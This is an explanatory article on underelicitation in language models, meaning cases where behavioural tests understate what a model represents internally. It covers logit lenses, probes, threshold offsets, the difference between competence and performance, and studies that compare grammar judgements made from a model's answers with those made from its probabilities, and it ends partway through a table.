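# Underelicitation: whether tests of behaviour understate what language models represent internally

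## What an evaluation can read from a language model

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and predict how it continues. Most of what people know about their abilities comes from behavioural evaluations, in which testers ask a model questions and judge it only by the text it produces. The result depends on the test as well as the model. Rewording a question, allowing only two answers or adding solved examples can change the score a good deal, even though the model stays the same. Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a model to show an ability. Underelicitation occurs when a model scores lower on a test than it would with better elicitation.

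A language model computes its reply in many steps. The earlier steps produce many numbers that don't appear in the reply, and a tester with enough access to the model can read those too.

### From prompt to text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words of roughly four characters. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer computes an adjustment from the numbers there and, through a mechanism called attention, from those at earlier positions. It then adds the adjustment to the numbers at that position. The numbers that the layers update in this way are the model's activations. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had 1,600 of them per token at each of its 48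 layers.

What happens after the last layer is simple arithmetic, which *RomanLens* (2025) sets out in a few lines. The network multiplies the final activations, h, by a large table of learned weights called the unembedding matrix, W. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the result is one raw score, a logit, for every token that could come next:

z = W h

A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For token i,

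p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only the differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing.

Finally the software chooses a token. It can always take the one with the highest probability (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature divides all the logits by a fixed number before the draw, which makes it more or less random. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. The text doesn't include the scores, so someone who reads "no" cannot tell whether "no" had a probability of 51% or 99.9%.

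### Levels of reading

A tester can read the model at several points along this path.

| Level | What the tester gets | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Whatever the model writes | Ordinary use |
| Forced choice | One of the answers on offer | Ordinary use, or control over which tokens the software may pick |
| Token probabilities | How likely each candidate token was | A service that returns them, or the weights |
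| Logit lens | The tokens that an intermediate layer favours | The model's weights and activations |
| Probe | A trained classifier's verdict on the activations | The activations, plus labelled examples |

An evaluator can force a choice loosely, by asking for a single word, which the model may not give, or strictly, by restricting the model to the two answer tokens, so that the reply depends only on which logit is larger. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report free and forced answers separately, because a free reply may contain neither "yes" nor "no".

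The margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If the model can answer only "yes" or "no" and decoding is greedy, it answers "yes" when the margin is positive and "no" when it is negative. A tester who has only probabilities can compute the margin as log p(yes) − log p(no), because the softmax denominator cancels. This works only if no temperature setting has rescaled the logits.

A language model's activations have the same shape at every layer, so the logit lens can multiply the activations at an intermediate layer, such as layer 20, by the unembedding matrix as though that layer were the last. *LLM Microscope* (2025) writes this as z_ℓ = W h_ℓ, followed by the usual softmax. The output is a guess at what the model would write if the later layers did not run. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts the method's first use, on GPT-2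 in 2020, where the guesses moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. The same paper found that the logit lens is systematically biased towards some tokens until the very end of the network. Its remedy, the tuned lens, applies a small learned correction at each layer before the multiplication.

A probe predicts a property of a trial directly from the model's activations, without going through the vocabulary. Researchers collect activations from many trials, label each trial (true or false statement, valid or invalid argument), and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. They then test the classifier on trials that weren't used to fit it. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

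Like the probe, the margin is a weighted sum of activations. As Villuri and colleagues point out, its weights are the "yes" row of the unembedding matrix minus the "no" row. The two differ in where their weights come from, and a probe can also read any layer. Each step from the final activations to the margin, and from the margin to a forced answer, can lose information but can't add any. So someone who sees only the answer can't do better, on average, than someone who sees the margin and uses it well.

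How much information is lost between a model's activations and its output depends on what one is looking for. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models an image of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was in it. They then trained probes to recover the object's properties from the models' activations and from their logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word. With the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the activations identified the object's colour from eight options with 85% accuracy, where guessing gives about 12%. Accuracy was 14% from the two logits for "yes" and "no", and 84% from the top thirty to forty logits. Nearly all the recoverable information about colour was therefore present in the output scores, but in the scores of words the model wasn't going to write.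 Some of the questions named the colour, which makes this a little less striking. Properties that the question left out could also be recovered, though less accurately. A probe of this sort shows that the information is available, but not whether the model uses it or knows it in any ordinary sense.

### What outsiders can get

In AI auditing, black-box access means being able to send a system queries and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), recent audits of the leading systems had mostly been black-box. An advantage of black-box access is that it tests what a chatbot's users see, which is only the text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, notes that black-box results are faithful to how the system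 behaves in practice.

Token probabilities fall between the two, and Fedzechkina and colleagues call this grey-box access. They write that many commercial services return only the top 20 candidates. When they simulated that restriction, the accuracy of their colour probe on Qwen3-VL-8B fell to between 37% and 48%, still well above guessing.

Even log probabilities seem to be becoming unavailable for the newest closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to drop requests for log probabilities unless they turn the model's reasoning off, and its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has no setting to turn reasoning off. Anthropic offers an interface that accepts software written for OpenAI's models, but the log probability field it returns is always empty, according to the Chinese edition of Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page. Google's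 position is less clear. Google Cloud documents a setting that returns log probabilities, but a developer who posted *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* got an error message stating that two Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro preview models don't support it. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports the same gap for Gemini 3.6 Flash, while the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. These are users' reports rather than a statement of policy, and Google could change this at any time.

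An outside tester of a closed model can normally get free text and the loose form of forced choice, and for some models token probabilities as well. The tester cannot apply a logit lens or a probe without the developer's help, so experiments that compare the levels rely on models with public weights, such as Qwen and Gemma.

### The same answer from different probabilities

Suppose a tester secretly alters something in half of the trials and asks the model in every trial whether anything is unusual. The yes-minus-no margin is −1.0 on ordinary trials and −0.2 on altered ones. Both are negative, so under greedy decoding the model always answers "no", and anyone who reads the transcript will conclude that the alteration had no effect, even though it raised the margin by 0.8.

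When there are only two possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)). A margin of −1.0 gives 27%, and −0.2 gives 45%. The alteration made "yes" much more likely, but the top answer did not change because the probability of "yes" was still below 50%.

A tester without access to probabilities could still catch this if the service samples its answers. One would ask the same question 100 times in each condition and count. The expected counts are 27 and 45, and chance moves each of them by only about 5. (With a reasoning model the count measures something slightly different, because every reply follows its own stretch of reasoning.)

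Real margins vary from trial to trial. For example, four ordinary trials might have margins of −1.5, −1.2, −0.9 and −0.4, and four altered ones might have margins of −0.5, −0.15, −0.1 and −0.05. The averages are still −1.0 and −0.2, and the top answer is still "no" in every trial.

The true positive rate is the share of altered trials in which the model's answer is "yes", and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary trials in which it is. Here both rates are zero and accuracy is 50%, the same as for a model that cannot detect the alteration.

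AUC describes the scores. It is the chance that a randomly picked altered trial has a higher margin than a randomly picked ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There are 16 ways to pair an altered trial with an ordinary one in this example. The altered trial has the higher margin in 15 of them, and the only exception is −0.5 against −0.4. The AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate as one slides the cut-off from high to low.)

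The model can have an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 50% because the AUC depends only on how the margins rank the trials, while accuracy also depends on the threshold, which is fixed at zero for the model's answers. A threshold of −0.6 would classify all four altered trials and one of the four ordinary trials as "yes", giving a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of 25% and seven correct answers out of eight.

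The threshold offset is the distance between the mean margin and the point where the answer flips. Villuri and colleagues measure it in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of the margins around their mean. The eight margins above have a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their mean is roughly 1.2 standard deviations below the threshold. Adding 0.6 to the "yes" logit on every trial would remove the offset, and is equivalent to moving the cut-off to −0.6. Some commercial services let users do this. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a setting, logit_bias, whose value the software adds to a token's logit before it samples, though not every model accepts every setting. Testers who choose the adjustment using the same eight trials they score will overrate the result, so they should fit it on one set of trials and score it on another.

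A shift of this kind cannot repair bad ranking. If altered and ordinary trials had the same distribution of margins, the AUC would be 0.5, and moving the cut-off would only trade one type of error for the other. A rise in true positives therefore means little on its own. Suppose that a new prompt adds 2 to every margin in the example. The model now answers "yes" to all four altered trials, but it also answers "yes" to all four ordinary ones, and the AUC is unchanged.

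### Ways of eliciting an ability

The easiest kind of elicitation is to change the wording. A tester can rephrase or reverse the question, reorder the options, or explain beforehand what sort of thing might happen. Adding worked examples before the question, known as few-shot prompting, is nearly as easy. The tester can also change the answer format by forcing a choice, relabelling the options ("A" and "B" instead of "yes" and "no"), or letting the model reason at length before it answers. Sampling repeatedly can also help, since a model that fails on its first try may succeed on one of the next fifty.

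Other methods need access to the model itself. Researchers can train it further on examples of the task. They can also change its activations while it runs, by adding a vector or by removing one component. (Concept injection uses the same operation to plant something for the model to notice.)

These methods differ in how strongly an improvement shows that the model already had the ability. Correcting the threshold adds one number and doesn't change the ranking of the cases, so whatever separates them must have come from the model. Further training gives the weakest evidence, because enough of it can teach a model something new. Long reasoning falls in between. Villuri and colleagues got a bigger gain from it than from moving the threshold, and they suggest that the extra text lets the model do more computation. If so, the better answer need not have existed anywhere inside the model when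 the tester first asked.

A probe doesn't change what the model outputs, so it isn't elicitation in this sense. If a probe does well where the model's written answers do badly, there is good reason to suspect underelicitation. To establish it, someone has to find a way of asking that gets the model to give the better answer.

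## The argument that outputs can understate what a model represents

Sometimes a model gets a question wrong while a probe on its activations gets it right. People who conclude that the model knew the answer all along rely on an argument like this:

1. A model's text comes from its activations through steps that can discard information.
2. The discarded information can bear on the task.
3. Information present in a model's activations is something the model has.
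4. So a failed behavioural test does not show that the model lacks the knowledge or ability.

A failed test is still evidence that a model lacks the ability, so the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Suppose that models with the ability fail a certain test 20% of the time, and models without it fail 95% of the time. A tester who thought both equally likely beforehand should be about 83% sure that a model that fails lacks the ability. If poor elicitation makes models with the ability fail 70% of the time, that figure drops to about 58%.

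The argument also doesn't establish that hidden abilities are common, only that they are possible. Estimating how common they are would require repeating a broad sample of failed tests with better elicitation and counting how many the models then pass. Published cases are a poor substitute because researchers look for gaps and are more likely to publish when they find one.

### How much survives into the output

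The claim that the later steps can discard information rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let V be the property a tester cares about, such as whether an argument is valid. Let h be the model's final activations, m the yes-minus-no margin and A the forced answer. The software computes m from h and A from m without consulting V again, so

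I(V; A) ≤ I(V; m) ≤ I(V; h)

Here I(V; A), the mutual information between V and A, is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about V. The inequality also holds under random sampling, because the random draw carries no information about V. Villuri and colleagues rely on a related theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953, which gives the corresponding result for how well anyone can predict V.

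The inequality permits a loss of information but doesn't require one. Whether an argument is valid amounts to at most one bit, and a yes-or-no answer can carry one bit, so a model could in principle convey all of it. If a model answers "yes" to everything, its answers carry no information about validity, so I(V; A) is zero even if h determines V completely.

Experiments can measure how much disappears in practice. In the picture experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues, the colour of the object in question survived in the scores (logits) of words that the model wasn't going to write. Information about the rest of the picture faded more gradually. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.60 from the activations, 0.84 from the top several hundred logits and 1.78 from the two answer logits, against a baseline of 2.00. In a test with ordinary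 photographs, the question was about something other than people. A probe could still tell whether a person was in the photograph with 94% accuracy from the activations and 92% from several hundred logits, but it did no better than guessing from the two answer logits.

Losing most of this does no harm, because the question wasn't about it. Image quality is different. The researchers blurred some pictures and added noise to others, and the models' answers shifted from "yes" to "no" as the damage grew. Someone who reads "no" would like to know whether the object was absent or the picture was a mess. A probe on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B predicted the noise level with a squared error of 0.01, against a baseline of 1.00. From the two answer logits the error was 0.78, and a probe named the type of damage correctly 37% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. (The paper describes noise as recoverable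 with high accuracy even from two logits, which is a generous reading of these numbers. For the two other models the figures for the type of damage were 49% and 51%.)

### Competence and performance

The idea that behaviour can understate knowledge is older than language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

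Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and recounts two cases in which psychologists had already used it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did know about gravity. In the other case, because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, a team raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing didn't require speech, his failure made it much more likely that the ability really was missing.

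According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the obstacles in language models include the prompt format, output limits and how software splits text into tokens. Its example is a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, taking a false-belief test. Such tests check whether the subject understands that another person believes something untrue. The model may be unable to reply in the required format but still show this understanding in the probabilities it gives to the possible completions.

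Researchers disagree about where in a model to look for competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking at the probabilities the model assigns to strings of text, and treats its answers to prompts as performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) instead measures competence by probing the model's activations. By that measure, competence exceeded performance, and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) improved performance while hardly changing competence. But treating a probe's accuracy as the model's competence assumes that the information in the activations belongs to the model. Looking-time studies of infants are simpler to interpret in this respect, because they measure something the infants themselves do.

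Test performance can also understate competence. A student who cheats passes a test without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses these examples and observes that people who study language models nearly always use the distinction between performance and competence to discount successes rather than to excuse failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a double standard that can result, where critics forgive people's slips but expect near-perfect accuracy from models. On its view, a model's errors can be excused if they come from an incidental obstacle, such as interference between circuits. If people's errors reflect their competence more closely than linguists tend to assume, those errors should count against people too.

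### What a model can put into words

A study of Anthropic's own models looks directly at which internal information a model can express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company published in July 2026, introduces a relative of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. Instead of skipping the later layers, it estimates what they tend to do. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations there would change the final activations, at the same token or a later one, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

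J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale it and apply the unembedding matrix as usual. (If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.) This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

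They then measured how much of a concept lies in the J-space. They recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split what remained into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, but it had nearly all the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. When the researchers swapped the inside part for that of another sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part at the same strength had this effect in 5% of trials, and in none once they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

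Variance measures the size of a pattern, and a small pattern can be enough to identify a concept, so the 6% figure doesn't mean that a model can report only 6% of what it represents.

A better example of information that a model uses without stating is the length of a line of text. The researchers gave the model passages with line breaks at a fixed width and had it continue them. It broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some sort of character count, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When they asked for the count directly, numbers appeared there at twenty positions in the prompt, and the model answered 46. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't affect the line breaks. The results were similar across eleven passages. The model was evidently using a quantity that it wasn't in a position to state until it was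 asked directly.

The lens covers only concepts that have a single-token name, and some of its readouts make no sense to a human reader, so the model could represent a number that the readout doesn't show. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are private. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, announces public code and a demonstration on open-weight models.

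### Whether the model has what a probe finds

The easiest premise to attack is that information in the activations belongs to the model. The data-processing inequality also applies to the step from prompt to activations, so the activations can't contain more information about V than the prompt does. A prompt that sets out a logic problem already determines whether the conclusion follows, so in the sense of mutual information it contains the answer before the model has processed it. A printed page with the same problem contains the answer in this sense too, and since a page can't do logic, having information must require more than mutual information.

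Another worry is that a probe with enough parameters and labelled examples can learn to do the task itself, using the activations only as a record of the prompt. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. To check a probe that predicts each word's grammatical category, researchers assign every word in the vocabulary a random category, keep it fixed wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels correspond to nothing in the language, a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what the model represents.

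Villuri and colleagues use a different comparison, namely how well one can predict the right answer without opening the model at all. Their baselines include the text of the answer, the difficulty of the task, a separate text encoder and the model's own margin. A probe that merely matches these gives nobody a reason to look inside. (Probes can even succeed on networks that nobody has trained.)

Another reply is to replace information with usable information, a notion that Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. One picks a family F of predictors, for instance all linear classifiers, and asks how well the best of them can do:

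H_F(V | h) = minimum over f in F of the average of −log f(V | h)

I_F(h → V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V | h)

The quantity in the first line is low when some predictor in F, given h, assigns a high probability to the true value of V. H_F(V) is the same quantity for predictors without access to h. If F contains every possible function, I_F is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can create usable information, much as decrypting a message does for readers who couldn't have broken the cipher. A linear classifier could extract almost nothing from the bare text of a logic problem, so if it does well on a model's activations, the model must have done most of the necessary computation. Activations still rank above the margin under this definition, because the margin is a linear function of the final activations.

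Villuri and colleagues say that a model knows V at a given layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict V from the activations there, and that it expresses V to the degree that V can be predicted from its answers. They have a reason to use linear observers, since the components of a transformer also read the activations through matrix multiplications. But researchers used labelled examples to teach the observer how to find V. The definition therefore makes "knows" measurable but leaves open whether the model itself can use the information.

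Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing stresses that a probe can decode information that the model never uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* illustrates this. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and four kinds of task, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all four. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The swap made little difference to the other two tasks. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had slipped a French sentence into it. The line-break case is the reverse, because there the model used a count that the lens didn't pick up.

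Interventions like these are the best available answer to Belinkov's objection. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, such swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Because the spider direction might already contain a bit of "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect at clearly earlier layers than the answer swaps, before the model had computed the answer.

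The same team also built ordinary probes for the unspoken middle step and split each one, as it had split the concepts, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held 10–15% of a probe's variance, and swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the team held the J-space fixed. Most of what such a probe picks up therefore has little effect of its own on the answer.

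Interventions can push activations into states that no ordinary prompt produces. The choice of prompt also matters. If a model fails a test, an intervention during that test may well show that the model isn't using the relevant information, because that could be why it failed. Finding another prompt under which the model does use the information, as with the line lengths, is more informative. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), which found no generally accepted framework for studying the competence of language models, also ties competence to the properties that causally determine performance. The premise is much easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that a model has a piece of information when its own later computation can use it under at least some prompts.

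### What it takes to have a capability

Abilities raise a further problem, since being able to do something isn't the same as holding information about it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin draw on older work about human abilities to propose that a model has the capability to do X when, roughly, it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They devote most of their effort to making "tried" precise for machine learning.

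On this account, a successful probe isn't enough to show a capability, because a capability depends on what the model would do if it tried. A failed test can also mislead, because it may not have got the model to try. The account is less clear about a model whose margins rank valid arguments above invalid ones but all fall on the "yes" side. One could say that the model tries and fails, or that it has the ability but a faulty way of reporting it. The rough version of the definition fits both descriptions, and the choice between them depends on what one holds fixed when imagining the model's attempt.

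People who build and test models tend to define capability by results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items. A single failure proves little, because the question may have been ambiguous or the software may have misread the answer. But under this definition, a model that fails throughout a group counts as weak in that area, regardless of what a probe finds in its internal representations.

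*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a problem within a fixed computing budget. The model can solve the problem reliably if this probability is above a threshold δ, and success is practically impossible if it is below a second threshold ε, which is close to zero. Many cases fall in between. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in fifty, so whether it "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts the tester allows and whether anyone can identify a correct one.

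### Why elicitation needs a limit

This means that whenever a model fails a test, someone can reply that the tester hasn't tried hard enough, unless there is a limit on what counts as elicitation. Enough training can put almost any ability into a model. A network with random weights can become a strong chess player after training on chess, and nobody infers that it could already play. If unlimited training counted as elicitation, nearly every model would have nearly every ability in hidden form, and no test could show that an ability was missing.

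Milder methods can also supply an ability the model lacked. A long prompt may explain how to solve the problem, and worked examples may resemble the test items so closely that the model can answer by copying. Researchers who know the right answers could even add a "yes" vector to the activations only on trials where "yes" is correct, which would produce a perfect score without revealing anything about what the model represents.

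Testers can reduce the risk of mistaking a newly taught skill for an existing one by deciding beforehand how many examples, how many attempts and how much training to allow. They can test the model on kinds of problem not used in the elicitation. They can also run the same procedure on a model that almost certainly lacks the skill. If that model improves just as much, the procedure is probably teaching the skill, and the original model's improvement is weak evidence that it already had it.

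How much help a test should give a model depends on the test's purpose. If the concern is misuse of a model with public weights, there is good reason to include further training, because any user with the hardware can do the same. A test of what the model represents now should allow far less help.

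## Judging grammar by question and by probability

Grammar is a good subject for comparing a language model's answers with its probabilities, because a tester can examine its grammar without asking it anything. The model assigns a probability to every sentence. If it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", it has learned something about English verbs, even if it can't answer questions about them.

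That pair comes from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), in which Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared the two methods. Several linguists had recently asked GPT-3 or ChatGPT to judge sentences and drawn strong conclusions from the poor answers. Hu and Levy wanted to know whether such answers reflect what a model has learned about language.

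### One pair of sentences, both ways

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log P(sentence) = Σ_n log P(word n | words 1 to n − 1)

Both sentences begin with "Every child", so the log probabilities of those words cancel when the tester subtracts one total from the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 10% and "have" 0.2%. It then gives "studied" a probability of 0.3% after "has" and 0.2% after "have". The grammatical sentence is 50 × 1.5 = 75 times as probable as the other, a difference of 4.3 in log probability. The model gets the pair right, as it would with a much smaller difference.

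Hu and Levy also tested the same pair by question, asking the model whether each sentence was a good sentence of English and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose the log probability of "Yes" exceeds that of "No" by 2.0 for the correct sentence and by 1.2 for the incorrect one. "Yes" is more probable both times, so the model scores 50%, even though the margin is larger for the correct sentence.

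They also showed the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better. They compared the probabilities of "1" and "2", then swapped the sentences and asked again, because some models give a higher probability to "1" whichever sentence it labels.

### What Hu and Levy found

The experiments covered four tasks.

| Task | Material | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Supply the last word |
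| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview" | Pick the likelier ending |
| Sentence judgement | 735 pairs from two grammar test sets | Judge each sentence alone |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Pick the better sentence |

The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters (learned weights), and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. All are now several generations old. Each task came with three wordings of the question. One was simple, one was an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and one was more complex. In word prediction, the complex wording put the question between the unfinished sentence and the answer.

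Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted final words best under the writing-assistant instruction. Every model that beat guessing on the grammar questions did better when it saw both sentences than when it judged them one at a time.

Asking the model about one sentence at a time puts the question method at a slight disadvantage, because only that method requires each sentence to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Asking the model to compare sentences removes this disadvantage, but using probabilities still generally gave better results.

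Hu and Levy also checked whether the two methods agreed. In the paired tasks, they calculated the difference in log probability between the two sentences or endings and the corresponding difference between the model's answers, then correlated these differences across items. The correlation was strongest for word prediction and broadly weakened as tasks came closer to comparing whole sentences. It also tended to be weaker with the complex wording than with the simple one. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would show no such decline. When asked which word is most likely to follow "The keys to the cabinet", it would give "are" the same probability as when it continued the phrase.

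Two methods can both pick the right sentence in every pair and still correlate weakly, if pairs that are clear-cut by one method are close calls by the other.

Even in 2023, probabilities didn't always give better results than questions. In a preliminary test in Mandarin, GPT-3.5 got about 60% of sentence comparisons right when judged by its probabilities and 80% when asked a question. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may assign poor probabilities to a Chinese sentence on its own and benefit from the extra Chinese text in the question.

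### Why small models lose more

To answer a question about which of two sentences is more grammatical, a model has to interpret the request, keep the sentences apart and match its preference to a number. These steps have little to do with grammar, and developmental psychologists call them task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands hide more of the ability of smaller models than of larger ones.

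They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For number puzzles and trick questions, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose among fixed options by probability. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with measuring the probability it assigned to the word or sentence itself.

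For tasks with right and wrong answers, the researchers measured the gap between the easier and the harder format in log odds. An accuracy of p has log odds of log(p / (1 − p)), so a model that scores 80% by probability and 60% by question has a gap of 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. For word prediction, they used the difference in log probability.

The gap shrank with model size in three of the four domains. The evidence was fairly strong for number puzzles (p = 0.009) and word prediction (p = 0.005) but borderline for grammar (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, the grammar gap hardly changed with size, because none of those models did much better than guessing when asked. Model size had no significant effect on the gap for trick questions.

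Training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training. Its directly measured word predictions soon levelled off at a high value, while its answers to a question about the next word kept improving. Someone who relied on the question would have concluded that the model learned to predict words later than it really did. (They left grammar out of this part because even the finished OLMo 7B did badly on the grammar question.)

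### Whether the answers track the model's own probabilities

Larger models might do better on questions about grammar because they are better at drawing on the predictions they use to produce text. They might also answer from what they learned about grammar separately, from textbooks and online discussions. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to distinguish these explanations using 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

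For each pair of sentences S1 and S2, they calculated two preferences:

D = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

M = ½ [log P("1" | S1 first) − log P("2" | S1 first) + log P("2" | S2 first) − log P("1" | S2 first)]

D is calculated from the probabilities of the sentences themselves, and M from the answers to a question about them. Averaging over both orders removes any constant bias towards answering "1". If the log odds of "1" over "2" are 1.5 with S1 first and 0.5 with S2 first, "1" is more probable both times, but M is (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, a mild preference for S1.

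They then correlated each model's M with every model's D, including its own. A model's answers should match its own probabilities to some extent simply because similar models give similar results. But if the answers draw on those probabilities, they should match them better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The set included some nearly identical models, such as OLMo-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights.

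The models were accurate by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about which pairs were hard. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25. If both methods were 90% accurate, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only about 87%.

For the main test, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. No correlation between M and D exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of its near-twins or other models in its family, and only 0.03 better than those of unrelated models. When the researchers adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A simpler test, in which models chose between two possible next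 words, gave the same negative result.

The comparison with the closest twins is limited evidence because their probabilities were so similar that a model using its own would have predicted its twin's almost as well. The low correlations within each model are stronger evidence, because answers read directly from D should have matched it closely.

The models did well by both methods, whereas a model with no grammatical knowledge would do no better than guessing by either. The result suggests that the knowledge they use to answer questions about sentences is partly separate from the knowledge they use to produce them, much as someone can learn the rules of a foreign language from a book and still speak it by ear. This is evidence against privileged access, a condition for introspection, but not against grammatical knowledge. Song and colleagues also note that a null result doesn't rule out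 introspection in other settings, such as larger closed models.

Size again affected which method did better. Below 70 billion parameters the probabilities were more accurate, and from 70 billion upwards the questions were.

### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

In all of these grammar tests, the researchers asked a question and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of "1" and "2", as the next token, rather than letting the models write out their answers. Many multiple-choice tests similarly compare the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply. This method can misrepresent an assistant that tends to begin with "Sure!".

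*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared each model's most likely option letter with the answer it then wrote. A related paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), added Google's Gemma 7B. The results below are for MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, with models instructed to reply with a single letter.

| Model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy by written answer | Accuracy by first letter |
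|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
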